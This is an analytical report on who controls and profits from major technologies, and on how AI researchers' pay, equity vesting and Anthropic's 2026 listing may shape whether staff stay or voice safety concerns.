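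Scientists controlled genetic engineering at first, and no incumbent owned it, but an incumbent later came to own one of its leading companies. Someone who studied P5 in 1980 would have rejected it.

### The World Wide Web

Tim Berners-Lee invented the Web while he was a salaried computer scientist at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund. He proposed it in 1989 and the next year wrote the first browser and server, the programs that display and send out web pages. CERN could have claimed his software, but on 30 April 1993 two of its directors signed a statement that CERN "relinquishes all intellectual property rights to this code", which let anyone use, copy, change or sell it.

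Berners-Lee had pressed for this. Earlier that year the University of Minnesota had announced fees for some users of Gopher, a rival system that was then more popular, and many developers had turned away from it. He feared that any doubt about ownership would drive developers away from the Web too. CERN's release removed that doubt, but it also left nobody able to set conditions on what others did with the code. CERN issued later versions under an open licence, which kept them free to use but let CERN keep the copyright.

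The money from the Web went to people other than its inventor. Students and staff at the University of Illinois wrote Mosaic, the browser that made the Web popular. One of them, Marc Andreessen, left and started Netscape with Jim Clark, an experienced businessman who hired much of the Mosaic team. Netscape's shares doubled on their first day of trading in 1995. Microsoft then gave its own browser away with Windows, and Netscape agreed to sell itself to the internet company AOL in 1998. American courts later found that Microsoft had broken competition law, but by then the damage to Netscape was permanent.

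Google began with a method for ranking web pages that Larry Page and Sergey Brin invented as students at Stanford. Stanford owned the patent and licensed it to their company in exchange for shares, which the university later sold for $336 million. That is more than Stanford and the University of California made from the Cohen-Boyer patents. Page and Brin kept control by holding shares that carried ten votes each, as Chen did.

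Berners-Lee moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1994 and founded the World Wide Web Consortium, where companies and other members agree on technical standards. He led it for decades but could not force browser companies to follow its standards. In 2017 he approved a standard for playing copy-protected video, over strong objections from digital rights groups. He argued that browser makers would support such video whether the consortium approved or not. Two years later the consortium left the main standard for web pages to a group whose steering members were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Google's Chrome is now by far the most widely used browser.

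P2 was false for the Web, because the core technology had no owner after 1993. Companies, rather than the Web's inventor or the public, still came to dominate its use because they owned the most popular browsers, search engines and social networks, along with the data centres behind them. Apart from Microsoft, most of these companies were founded in the 1990s or 2000s. They became incumbents because of the Web, which is nearly the reverse of P5.

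### What four famous cases can show

These four technologies are all famous, and a sample of famous technologies can overstate how often inventors lose control. Suppose there were 100 important technologies, and inventors lost control of 60 and kept control of 40. Suppose also that a technology became famous 30% of the time if a government or large company took it over, but only 5% of the time if its inventors kept it. If historians wrote only about the famous ones, they would cover 18 cases of lost control and 2 of kept control. Their readers would conclude that inventors lose control 90% of the time, when the true figure was 60%.

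The bias could also run the other way, because writers like founders who stay in charge. Edwin Land, for example, invented instant photography and ran Polaroid for over forty years.

Even a random sample of four would be weak evidence. If inventors lost control in all four cases, the true rate at which they lose it could still be as low as about 47%, because four losses in a row would then happen about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). These cases are also not independent. Kleiner's money went from one to another, and all four technologies came out of the same few decades in the United States and western Europe.

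A fair sample would need a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew who would control them. A panel's list of promising inventions from 1960 would work if researchers followed the failures as well as the successes. Patents alone would miss the Web. The researchers would have to decide in advance who counted as an inventor. At Los Alamos that could mean Oppenheimer, the few dozen leading physicists or several thousand staff. They would answer the same four questions 5, 10 and 20 years after each invention, using contracts, shareholder votes and laws instead of the reputations of the people involved. With about 100 technologies, they could estimate to within 10 percentage points how often inventors lose control.

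Such a study could also test whether inventors have the most freedom when their next step is cheap, which these cases only suggest. Eight engineers could leave Shockley and start a new company with $1.4 million, and Genentech started with $1,000 from its founders, whereas nobody could have built a site like Hanford privately. The Web weakens the pattern, because it was the cheapest of the four to build and large companies still came to dominate it.

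Individual cases are more useful for refuting claims that something must happen. The atomic bomb shows that scientists can lose control of what they build without getting rich or working for an incumbent that owns the result. Fairchild Semiconductor shows that people can own most of a company's shares but control none of its votes. The table answers the four questions for each technology and includes later changes where they matter.

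| Technology | Who employed the scientists | Who got rich | Who owned the technology | Who decided its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Universities and companies, mostly on government contracts | None of the leading scientists, from the bomb itself | The US government | The President, with advice from officials and a few senior scientists |
| Transistor | AT&T, then Beckman Instruments and Fairchild Camera | The eight founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, and later the founders of companies such as Intel | AT&T, which had to license its patents from 1956 | Many manufacturers and their customers, including the military |
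| Genetic engineering | Universities, and later also companies such as Genentech | Boyer, Swanson and their early investors | Universities owned the Cohen-Boyer patents, and companies owned the drugs | Scientists and the NIH for early experiments, then drug companies and regulators |
| World Wide Web | CERN | Founders of and investors in Web companies, but not Berners-Lee | Nobody, after 1993 | Anyone at first, then increasingly a few large companies |

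## What AI researchers are paid and on what terms

The census records of AI researchers' pay end in 2021 and leave out unsold shares, which at frontier AI companies can now be worth many times the salary. Newer evidence comes from visa applications, job advertisements, news reports and, since October 2026, the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

Salary is usually the smallest part of a senior researcher's pay. It is also the easiest to check, because American employers have to state a wage when they apply for certain work visas. Business Insider found that Anthropic's applications in early 2025 offered technical staff between $300,000 and $690,000 a year, and OpenAI's offered up to $530,000.

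A signing bonus is a payment for joining a company, which the employee usually has to repay if she leaves within about a year. It often replaces equity that she gives up by changing jobs. A researcher with 3,000 unvested stock units at a share price of $200 loses $600,000 by leaving, so a company that wants to hire her has to make up most of that loss.

The rest is mainly equity. Young companies tend to grant stock options, because their shares are cheap enough for employees to buy. Anthropic's early options had an average exercise price (the fixed price at which the holder can buy) of 52 cents a share, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The options it granted in 2024 averaged $1.30. An option to buy at $60 is less attractive because it pays nothing unless the share price rises above that, so companies often switch to restricted stock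 units once their shares become expensive. After June 2026 Anthropic's board approved about 91 million units, worth roughly $64 each by the calculation in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. All these prices are adjusted for Anthropic's ten-for-one share split in September 2026.

Anthropic also matches shares that its staff give to charity. People hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company donates three more for each one. People hired later can pledge up to a quarter, and the company donates one more for each.

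### When equity becomes cash

Most of Anthropic's stock units vest over four years of service. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, the units also carried a second condition, that nobody would receive the shares until Anthropic was about to list on a stock exchange. Private companies often add a condition like this because employees owe income tax when units turn into shares, and that tax is hard to pay if they can't sell the shares.

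Many companies also set a cliff, a minimum time before anything vests. With a one-year cliff, someone with 4,800 units vesting over four years gets nothing if she leaves after eleven months and 1,200 if she leaves after twelve. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI, which had already shortened its cliff to six months, had dropped the cliff for new staff. A recruit there risks less by joining and loses less by leaving soon afterwards.

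Some staff can sell shares before a listing, if the company arranges it. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy shares from people who had worked there for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Each could sell up to 20% of their holding, capped at $2 million. The price matched that year's March funding round, equivalent to $5.61 a share. An employee who sold the full $2 million gave up about 356,000 shares, which would have been worth almost $30 million at the listing in November 2026. If Anthropic had failed, though, the $2 million might have been all the employee received for their shares.

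A much larger sale followed in April 2026, when current and former Anthropic employees and other selected shareholders sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for a total of $4.66 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* takes these figures from Anthropic's filing. OpenAI's staff still depend on such sales, and in October 2025 they sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. In November 2026 OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion but was still delaying its own listing, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026).

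After a listing, a lock-up agreement normally stops insiders from selling for three to six months. Anthropic released its shares in stages. Employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* ties that second release to the first quarterly results, but IBTimes UK and VCCircle link it to the annual ones. Most employees will then have to set the number of shares, price and date of each sale at least 30 days ahead, and many 60 days ahead. This rule protects staff who know about the company's finances from accusations of insider trading. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reported that the founders cannot sell most of their stock for a year.

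These delays can be expensive. Suppose an employee owned 40,000 shares when trading began on 19 November 2026. She could have sold 4,000 that day at the closing price of $97.17, for about $389,000 before tax. On 24 November the price fell as low as $80.01, according to the German article *Anthropic Aktie*. Her other 36,000 shares, which she could not yet sell, were then worth about $618,000 less.

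### The bidding for researchers in 2025 and 2026

The most famous offers are the least certain. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few leadership posts involved such sums, and that these were not simply signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, who had just left OpenAI for Meta, said it was "fake news" that he had received such a bonus. Altman had a reason to make Meta look reckless, and Meta had a reason to play down the offers because its existing staff might have asked for more money.

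Later that summer, news reports said Meta had offered $250 million over four years to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, by Schneier and Sanders, also describes the offer only as "reportedly" made. It averages $62.5 million a year, more than twenty times what an AI researcher at the 99th percentile of industry pay earned in 2021, after adjusting for inflation. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Meta had offered a co-founder of another start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, as much as $1.5 billion over six years. A Meta spokesman called that description inaccurate and ridiculous.

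Reported pay totals usually assume that the person stays for the whole period, and often that the share price rises or the person meets performance targets. Someone with a four-year package who leaves after one year may keep a quarter of it or less. A reported total is therefore closer to the most a person might receive than to a salary.

Such offers can still make sense for a company that spends heavily on compute. If a researcher's ideas made $50 billion of chips and data centres 1% more productive, the gain would be worth about $500 million. Schneier and Sanders think companies are paying for a myth, the lone engineer who achieves ten times as much as a colleague. They cite a study of papers published between 1900 and 2011, which found that larger teams consistently produced work with more impact. That is good evidence that research needs teams, but it does not show that every member is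 equally hard to replace, and a company bidding for one person may already have the rest of the team.

OpenAI publishes no accounts, so figures for staff pay come from leaks and from documents it shows to investors. Until it reorganised in October 2025, it granted staff rights to part of its future profits, called profit participation units, instead of ordinary shares. At the end of 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay for that year averaged about $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees, or about $6 billion in total. The newspaper found that, after adjusting for inflation, this average was about 34 times that of 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public.

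Anthropic recorded $1.2 billion of stock-based pay for 2025 and $2.2 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $286 million in the first half of 2025. These sums are not comparable with OpenAI's because they exclude Anthropic's stock units. Accounting rules did not let the company count the cost of the units until the listing they depended on became probable. The $5.8 billion of units that the board approved after June 2026 better reflects how hard Anthropic was competing for staff. It would average about $1.1 million per person across all 5,300 employees, although new recruits probably got much more than people who already had large holdings.

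| Figure | Where it comes from | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Signing bonuses of $100 million at Meta | OpenAI's chief executive | Meta disputed it |
| $250 million over four years for one researcher at Meta | News reports | Reported only |
| Up to $1.5 billion over six years for another researcher at Meta | The Wall Street Journal | Meta disputed it |
| An average of $1.5 million in stock-based pay at OpenAI in 2025 | The Wall Street Journal | Reported only |
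| $5.8 billion of stock units at Anthropic after June 2026 | Anthropic's filing | Confirmed |
| 14 million options for Anthropic's chief financial officer in 2024 | Anthropic's filing | Confirmed |

The options in the last row had an exercise price of $1.30, so at $83 a share they would bring him about $1.1 billion before tax.

### What Anthropic's staff held at the listing

On 17 November 2026, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The company set the price at $83 the next day. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares, including extra shares that the banks running the sale had the right to take. Seven technology companies, most of them suppliers of Anthropic's chips or cloud computing, bought another 313 million at the same price.

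At the end of September, Anthropic had unexercised options outstanding on 1.77 billion shares, at an average exercise price of $2.91. It had also promised 1.03 billion shares through stock units, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*. The table subtracts the exercise price from the value of each option.

| Award | Number of shares | Value of each at an $83 share price | Total |
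|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 1.77 billion | $80.09 | $142 billion |
| Stock units | 1.03 billion | $83.00 | $85 billion |
| Both | 2.80 billion | | $227 billion |

The $227 billion total is about $43 million for each of 5,300 employees. News reports mostly gave $232 billion and $44 million. NDTV Profit reached those figures by multiplying all 2.8 billion shares by $83 without subtracting the exercise price, which adds about $5 billion. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives a slightly higher number of other awards, over 1.1 billion. At $83 each, 1.1 billion awards are worth $91 billion, and adding $142 billion for the options makes $233 billion. The $232 billion and $233 billion totals are close only because the first leaves out the exercise price and the second includes more awards.

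Anthropic reported a smaller gain on the options, $119 billion at the end of September. Dividing this by 1.77 billion options gives $67.23 each, and adding back the $2.91 exercise price gives a share price of about $70. Protos calculated that the board had valued a share at a similar amount, between $69.52 and $73.35. It based this on the $2 billion cost Anthropic recorded for matching its employees' donations, which the company later covered with about 28 million shares. The $119 billion is therefore the gain on the same options before the listing, and the higher price in November added about $23 billion.

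About $73 billion of the $119 billion in options had vested. At $83 a share, the vested options were worth about $87 billion, assuming they had the same average exercise price as the rest. None of the 1.03 billion stock units had met its service condition by the first day of trading. So around $140 billion of the $227 billion still depended on people staying in their jobs.

Much of this wealth came from the rise in Anthropic's share price after it granted the units. Based on the costs in its filing, the units, including those approved after June, were worth at most about $32 billion when people received them, compared with $85 billion at a share price of $83. OpenAI's $1.5 million average values one year's grants at the price when the company made them. Anthropic's $43 million values several years' grants at a much later price, so it does not mean that Anthropic offered its staff almost thirty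 times as much.

Every $10 change in the share price adds or removes about $28 billion, or $5.3 million per employee. But even if the price fell to $8.30, a tenth of the offer price, the average option would still be worth more than $5.

### Why the average misleads

An employee's wealth depends heavily on when she joined. An employee granted options on $1 million of shares in 2024, at $1.30 each, could buy about 769,000 shares, and her gain at $83 a share is about $63 million. An employee granted $1 million of units in the summer of 2026, at $64 each, has about 15,600, worth $1.3 million at $83.

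Most of Anthropic's staff are closer to the second person. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, so at least 82% had joined in between. But most of the options must be fairly old, because their average exercise price is only $2.91. If the older options have an exercise price of $1.30 and the newer ones $14.10, the price investors were paying by September 2025, the newer ones make up only about an eighth of the total. Exercise prices are usually lower than what investors pay, so the true fraction could be larger. Still, a fairly small group of early employees probably holds most of the options, which account for more than 60% of the $227 billion. Some of that group have since left, and dividing the total by the current number of staff leaves them out.

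Anthropic did not report how much equity individual employees hold, except for a few executives. Two firms' estimates differ widely. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that about 5,100 employees had equity worth more than $1 million, as Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports. Of these, about 2,800 had more than $10 million and about 600 had more than $100 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million. Both firms modeled these totals using guesses about hiring dates, grant sizes, departures and earlier sales. In a report carried by VCCircle, Reuters said it could not verify either estimate.

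Part of the difference comes from what the firms counted. Sacra included only vested equity, before tax, and assumed the company was worth $1.35 trillion. Someone who joined in early 2026 with $2 million of unvested units could be a millionaire in Hill's count but not in Sacra's. Sacra also included former employees, which should have made its number larger, so the firms' estimates for current staff differ by even more than their totals do.

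If Hill's numbers are right and about 2,800 of the 5,300 employees had more than $10 million, the median employee had slightly more than $10 million, about a quarter of the average. The 2,500 or so with less could have held at most $23 billion together, about a tenth of the total. A median that high would still be extraordinary for a company's whole staff. SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 after more than twenty years in business, reportedly made about 4,400 of its 22,000 employees millionaires.

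### Staff, founders and outside investors

The percentages in the table are based on a total of about 16.2 billion Anthropic shares. That total combines figures from Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), a republished market commentary: 13.20 billion shares in existence after the sale, the extra 147 million the banks then took, 1.77 billion options and 1.07 billion unvested units. The figure for unvested units is slightly higher than NDTV Profit's.

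| Holder | Shares | Share of 16.2 billion | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, through options and unvested units | 2.84 billion | 18% | $231 billion, after the cost of using the options |
| The seven founders | 1.66 billion | 10% | $138 billion |
| Everyone else | 11.69 billion | 72% | $970 billion |

The founders' total comes from Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth*, which gives each of them between 232 and 244 million shares, less what they sold in November. The total includes a few options and units that also appear in the staff's row. "Everyone else" is mostly outside investors, such as Amazon, Google and people who bought at the listing. It also includes shares that employees already own outright, so the staff's true share is higher than 18%. Freedom Bunker's count leaves out 2.05 billion shares that Anthropic has set aside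 for future grants. Including them lowers the staff's existing awards to about 16% of 18.2 billion shares, although current staff and later recruits will receive some of the reserve.

The average founder had about $19.7 billion, more than 450 times the average for staff. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the listing, or 1.4% of their holding, for about $280 million. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges are voluntary and the founders can withdraw them.

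Outside investors have most of the gains because they supplied most of the money. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, Anthropic's earlier shareholders paid an average of $11.49 a share, and the first investors paid the equivalent of 26 cents in 2021. The first employees got options at similarly low prices, so financially they resemble early investors who contributed work instead of money. People who bought later, at $83, had a loss within a week.

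Anthropic's staff made far more money than the ordinary inventors in earlier studies, such as the Finnish inventors who received about 8% of the rise in pay that followed a patent application. The two groups' percentages aren't directly comparable, because the Finnish figure leaves out the value of the employer's shares. Anthropic's staff did better because the company gave them a large stake while its valuation was still low. A tiny chemical company that paid its staff in options and grew to be worth a trillion dollars would also have made them rich.

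The stake rewards joining early rather than invention as such. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, told Reuters that a very junior employee who joined early should do better than a very senior one who joined just before the listing. A scientist who arrived in 2026 and made an important discovery could end up with a fraction of what an early office assistant has. Nobody has published how much of the $227 billion belongs to researchers. Anthropic is also one of the most successful start-ups in history, whereas options in a typical start-up end up worth little or nothing.

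Staff receive Class A shares, which carry votes, but the founders and a separate trust hold most of the power to choose directors.

### Lower-paid staff and contractors

Anthropic's support staff shared in the equity, at least for a time. In May 2024 the company advertised for an administrative business partner to manage calendars, organise conferences and handle expense claims. It offered a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 and described equity as "a major component of the total compensation". Marcelo Ballve, Sacra's head of research, said that start-ups often do this but tend to stop as they grow and can afford better salaries. He expects Anthropic to reserve large grants at hiring for the people it most wants to recruit. An assistant hired in 2027 may therefore earn a similar salary to one hired in 2024 but receive almost none of the equity.

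Most people who work for an AI company without being its employees get nothing when it goes public. Anthropic grants some units to "service providers" other than employees, and its lock-up rules mention consultants, so a few advisers will have benefited. But AI companies hire outsourcing firms for much of the work of writing and rating example answers, and those firms usually pay their employees only a wage.

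Time reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya employed by Sama, an outsourcing company, had taken home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text. OpenAI used the labels to make its models safer. At $2 an hour, a year of full-time work would pay about $4,000. Detailed labels can improve a model much as a researcher's new training method can, but these workers were easier to replace and had no OpenAI shares to hold until a stock market listing.

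## Whether pay changes what researchers do

P3, the premise that pay gives inventors the owners' interests, could work through four mechanisms, and each predicts something different about how researchers behave.

- Selection: high pay mostly attracts people who care about money. If so, researchers who join companies will differ from other researchers before they earn anything there.
- Share-price interest: anyone with equity gains when the share price rises. Staff with more equity will be keener on decisions that raise it, such as releasing a model early, whether or not their shares have vested.
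- Lock-in: people normally lose unvested equity if they leave or the company dismisses them. Researchers with a lot of it will tend to stay and keep quiet, and will leave or speak out more often once it vests.
- Independence: someone who is already rich doesn't need the job. Researchers with a lot of vested equity will find it cheaper to resign or to criticise the company.

Independence counts against P3. Lock-in supports P3 only partly, because lock-in can make people act as the owners would like without changing what those people want.

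Suppose two employees of the same company, Ema and Finn, each have a salary of $500,000 and equity worth $10 million. Ema joined early, and 90% of her equity has vested. Finn joined recently, and 10% of his has. The rest will vest evenly over the next three years.

| | Ema | Finn |
|---|---|---|
| Vested equity | $9 million | $1 million |
| Unvested equity | $1 million | $9 million |
| Loss if the share price falls by 10% | $1 million | $1 million |
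| Loss from leaving now | $1 million | $9 million |
| Average loss from speaking out, if one critic in five gets dismissed | $200,000 | $1.8 million |
| Yearly income from vested equity at 4%, before tax | $360,000 | $40,000 |

Ema and Finn have the same reason to oppose a safety delay that would lower the share price. But Finn would give up $3 million a year by leaving, six times his salary, while Ema could live comfortably without working. When Anthropic listed, most of its staff were in a position closer to Finn's because they had joined in the previous two years.

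A rival AI company could compensate Finn for the unvested equity he would lose by leaving, as signing bonuses often do. A university or a campaign group could not afford to. Unvested equity therefore discourages researchers from becoming independent critics much more than from joining a competitor.

### Who takes the job

Scientists give up money for things they value. In 2004, the economist Scott Stern compared several job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologists and found that those with more scope to do science, including the freedom to publish, came with lower pay. This was true even among offers from outside universities.

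The effect appeared only when Stern compared offers to the same person. Suppose an excellent biologist can earn $100,000 at a company that lets her publish or $120,000 at one that doesn't, and an average biologist faces the same choice between $70,000 and $84,000. Each would give up about 17% of the higher salary to be able to publish. If the excellent biologist takes the job with publishing and the average one takes the job without it, someone comparing their salaries of $100,000 and $84,000 would conclude that the freedom to publish comes with higher pay.

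Individual prices vary widely around the average. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in how freely they could publish. Many cared little about this freedom, and some seemed to consider publishing a burden. More able scientists wanted more extra pay to give up publishing. The jobs were hypothetical, so the scientists gave up nothing by their answers. Still, the results imply that a secretive company can hire cheaply if it accepts people who don't mind secrecy, but must pay more for the best scientists.

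Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science*, had earlier surveyed over 400 doctoral students in science and engineering. Those who preferred industry cared less about independence, publishing and basic research, and more about salary and access to resources. Because the students had not yet started these careers, their future employers could not have caused the differences. This is good evidence for selection, although wanting access to resources is a different motive from wanting a high salary.

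Career preferences also change during training. Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers* describes another study by the same two researchers, who surveyed 854 doctoral students at 39 American universities at the start of their studies and again three years later. About 80% began with an interest in an academic career, and a third of those had lost it by the time they neared graduation.

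Pay gaps also partly reflect who chooses each career. *How much does it cost to be a scientist* found that scientists in industry earned 28% more than those in universities, but only 13% more after allowing for this selection and other personal differences. Such differences probably also explain some of the much larger gap among AI researchers, but these data don't show how much.

Start-ups seem to attract a different kind of person. *Can Technology Startups Hire Talented Early Employees* (2024) followed 2,394 people with doctorates in science and engineering from graduate school into their first jobs in industry. Able people who had said as students that they wanted to work for a start-up were the most likely to do so. Start-up employees earned about 17% less than people at established companies, and the gap was largest for the most able. Michael Roach, one of the researchers, told the University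 of Illinois News Bureau in *Top scientists, engineers choose startups over tech behemoths* that stock options were probably not why people took these jobs, because they knew that start-ups were risky. He said they valued independence and interesting work.

Anthropic's first employees may have cared unusually little about money, since they joined a new company with no product. But by 2026 a recruit could see how much earlier employees' options had come to be worth. If pay affects who joins, people who joined in the last year before the listing should care more about money, on average, than those who joined in 2021. The workforce's motives could therefore become fairly ordinary within five years even if nobody changed their mind. No published survey has compared the two groups.

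### What company researchers believe

If equity gave researchers the owners' interests, people inside AI companies should trust those companies more than outsiders do. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States in late 2024. Among the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government, so the gap does not simply reflect company staff being more trusting in general.

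The direction of the gap fits P3, but the gap could also arise because people who already trust companies are more likely to join them, or because people inside companies know that they behave better than outsiders think. The industry respondents were conference authors and speakers from all kinds of companies, and many of them hold no equity in a frontier AI company. Almost four in ten lacked confidence in companies like their own, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of P3.

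*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people, including seven researchers at frontier AI companies, four who used to work at one and nine academics, about AI that could do AI research itself. Most of them thought this carried serious risks. Everyone at the frontier companies said that colleagues discussed the subject regularly and that these discussions were encouraged, while academics had often given it little thought. One interviewee said that people in universities avoided the topic partly because they might lose funding.

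Working for a frontier AI company does not stop people from thinking about the dangers of AI. Some interviewees attributed this to selection, because "deep believers" in powerful AI move from universities to the companies. More sceptical interviewees said that companies depend on investors, so they have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. Investors can also take a warning that a product may soon improve itself as a sign that it is powerful, so someone with equity might find that warning easier to voice than a complaint about poor testing. The sample was small and not random, and only one researcher classified the answers.

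Money can influence research without changing any researcher's opinion. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 49% of the published work it examined had a tie to industry. Ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and rare in research on platform design. A company can produce this pattern by funding people who already study users, without anyone dropping a question or altering a finding. The paper couldn't show that funding caused the pattern, since researchers who study platform design may refuse company money.

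Technology companies also control the data that outsiders need, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out. In AI, the papers that the largest companies fund are more widely cited than others, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), so the topics those companies favour may spread further. These papers could also be cited more because better-funded work is better.

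These ties make universities a poor comparison group. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites 2020 research finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists had worked for or received money from a big technology company. It also says that five of the seventeen people who wrote a well-known article on AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose. If industry money makes people more trusting, it has probably affected some of Pew's university experts too, and the 21-percentage-point gap would understate its effect.

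### The price of speaking out

Ema's position is comfortable only if the company cannot take back her vested shares. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Under such terms, leaving and remaining free to criticise the company would cost Ema $10 million instead of $1 million, and Finn $10 million instead of $9 million. The rule therefore most discourages criticism from long-serving employees, whose vested shares would otherwise have made them independent.

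Daniel Kokotajlo left his AI governance job at OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. He expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After Vox's report, Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision allowing OpenAI to take back vested equity, and that it had never done so. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers, with Altman's signature on them. OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

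The threat could have worked even if OpenAI never carried it out. The people who drafted the agreement evidently expected money to buy silence, and some departing staff had signed. Kokotajlo's case shows that they could be wrong, although he may have been willing to lose more than most.

Jacob Coxon gave up equity in a different way, by resigning from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. He had spent the rest of the previous three years doing similar work at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was "acting responsibly", as quoted in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that none of his Anthropic equity had vested because employees had to stay six months. If he had been granted, say, $4 million of stock units vesting over four years, staying two more months would have brought him $500,000.

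Coxon said this meant he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still had equity in OpenAI, which might gain value if customers or investors left Anthropic, but this is an unlikely motive because he attacked both companies. The OpenAI shares matter more because they may have made it easier for him to give up the Anthropic ones. Strong lock-in failed to hold him, but he may also have had more money available than most people four months into a job. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so.

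Mills noted that other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after years in their jobs, presumably once their shares had vested. If so, the unvested shares may have kept them in their jobs, and the money may then have made it easier to leave. But they may also have needed years to become worried enough to resign.

Some people speak out and stay at their company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger may have risked less by saying this than a new recruit would have, because senior specialists are hard to replace.

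By contrast, Coxon wrote that many managers and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press but admit their fears in private, according to the Turkish translation of his post in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. His explanation for why they stay has little to do with pay. He thought many at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Someone who believes this and also owns $10 million of shares has two reasons to stay, and outsiders cannot tell which one matters.

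Equity may also make colleagues less welcoming to a critic. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) considers how outside reviewers could check whether a company follows its own safety rules, and warns that employees may censor themselves, especially if everyone gains from a higher market value. If a complaint took 1% off the value of Ema and Finn's company, and 5,000 colleagues held as much equity as they do, those colleagues would together lose $500 million. Confidentiality agreements and uncertainty about the law add to the problem. The paper's remedies include anonymous surveys and interviews, and bonuses for following the rules.

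Laws could reduce what researchers lose by speaking out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that existing whistleblower protections are generally stronger for government employees than for private ones. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends banning retaliation and paying rewards to people who report wrongdoing. A reward would have the opposite effect of equity, because the employee would earn it by exposing the company. But it would have to be worth $9 million to leave Finn no worse off, and neither measure would help Coxon, who objected to where a lawful race was heading.

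### Why resignations cannot measure silence

Suppose two companies each have 1,000 researchers. At the first, 200 researchers think the company is behaving dangerously, but lock-in is so strong that only 1% of them resign in public. At the second, only 20 think so, but 10% of them resign in public. Each company has two public resignations, so an outsider who counts them can't tell that concern is ten times as common at the first.

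Resignations may rise because more people have become worried, or because a share sale has given people who were already worried the money to leave. Those who stay may keep quiet because of their equity, but they may also agree with the company, have raised their worries internally, or believe they can do more good from inside.

Vesting dates offer a better test of pay's influence, because they change how much money researchers would lose by leaving but not what they think of the company. If unvested equity discourages people from leaving or speaking out, departures and public criticism should cluster just after large amounts vest. OpenAI created a useful comparison when it dropped its vesting cliff for new staff, since people hired just before and just after the change would otherwise be similar. The study would require each person's vesting schedule, which the companies hold, and a count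 of people who left quietly as well as the few who wrote about it.

### Offers that researchers refused

In the summer of 2025 Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly turned down a Meta package that the Wall Street Journal put at up to $1.5 billion. He joined Meta in October. His start-up said he had left for personal reasons, and the terms on which he joined Meta are not public, so neither his refusal nor his change of mind is strong evidence of how much he cared about money.

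Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that summer that many of his staff had also refused offers from Meta, and that Anthropic would not raise individuals' pay to match. But refusing may have been the better financial decision. Anthropic shares worth $10 million in March 2025 would have been worth about $148 million at the listing price. An employee with that stake who expected even a third of the rise could have turned down a $40 million offer out of self-interest.

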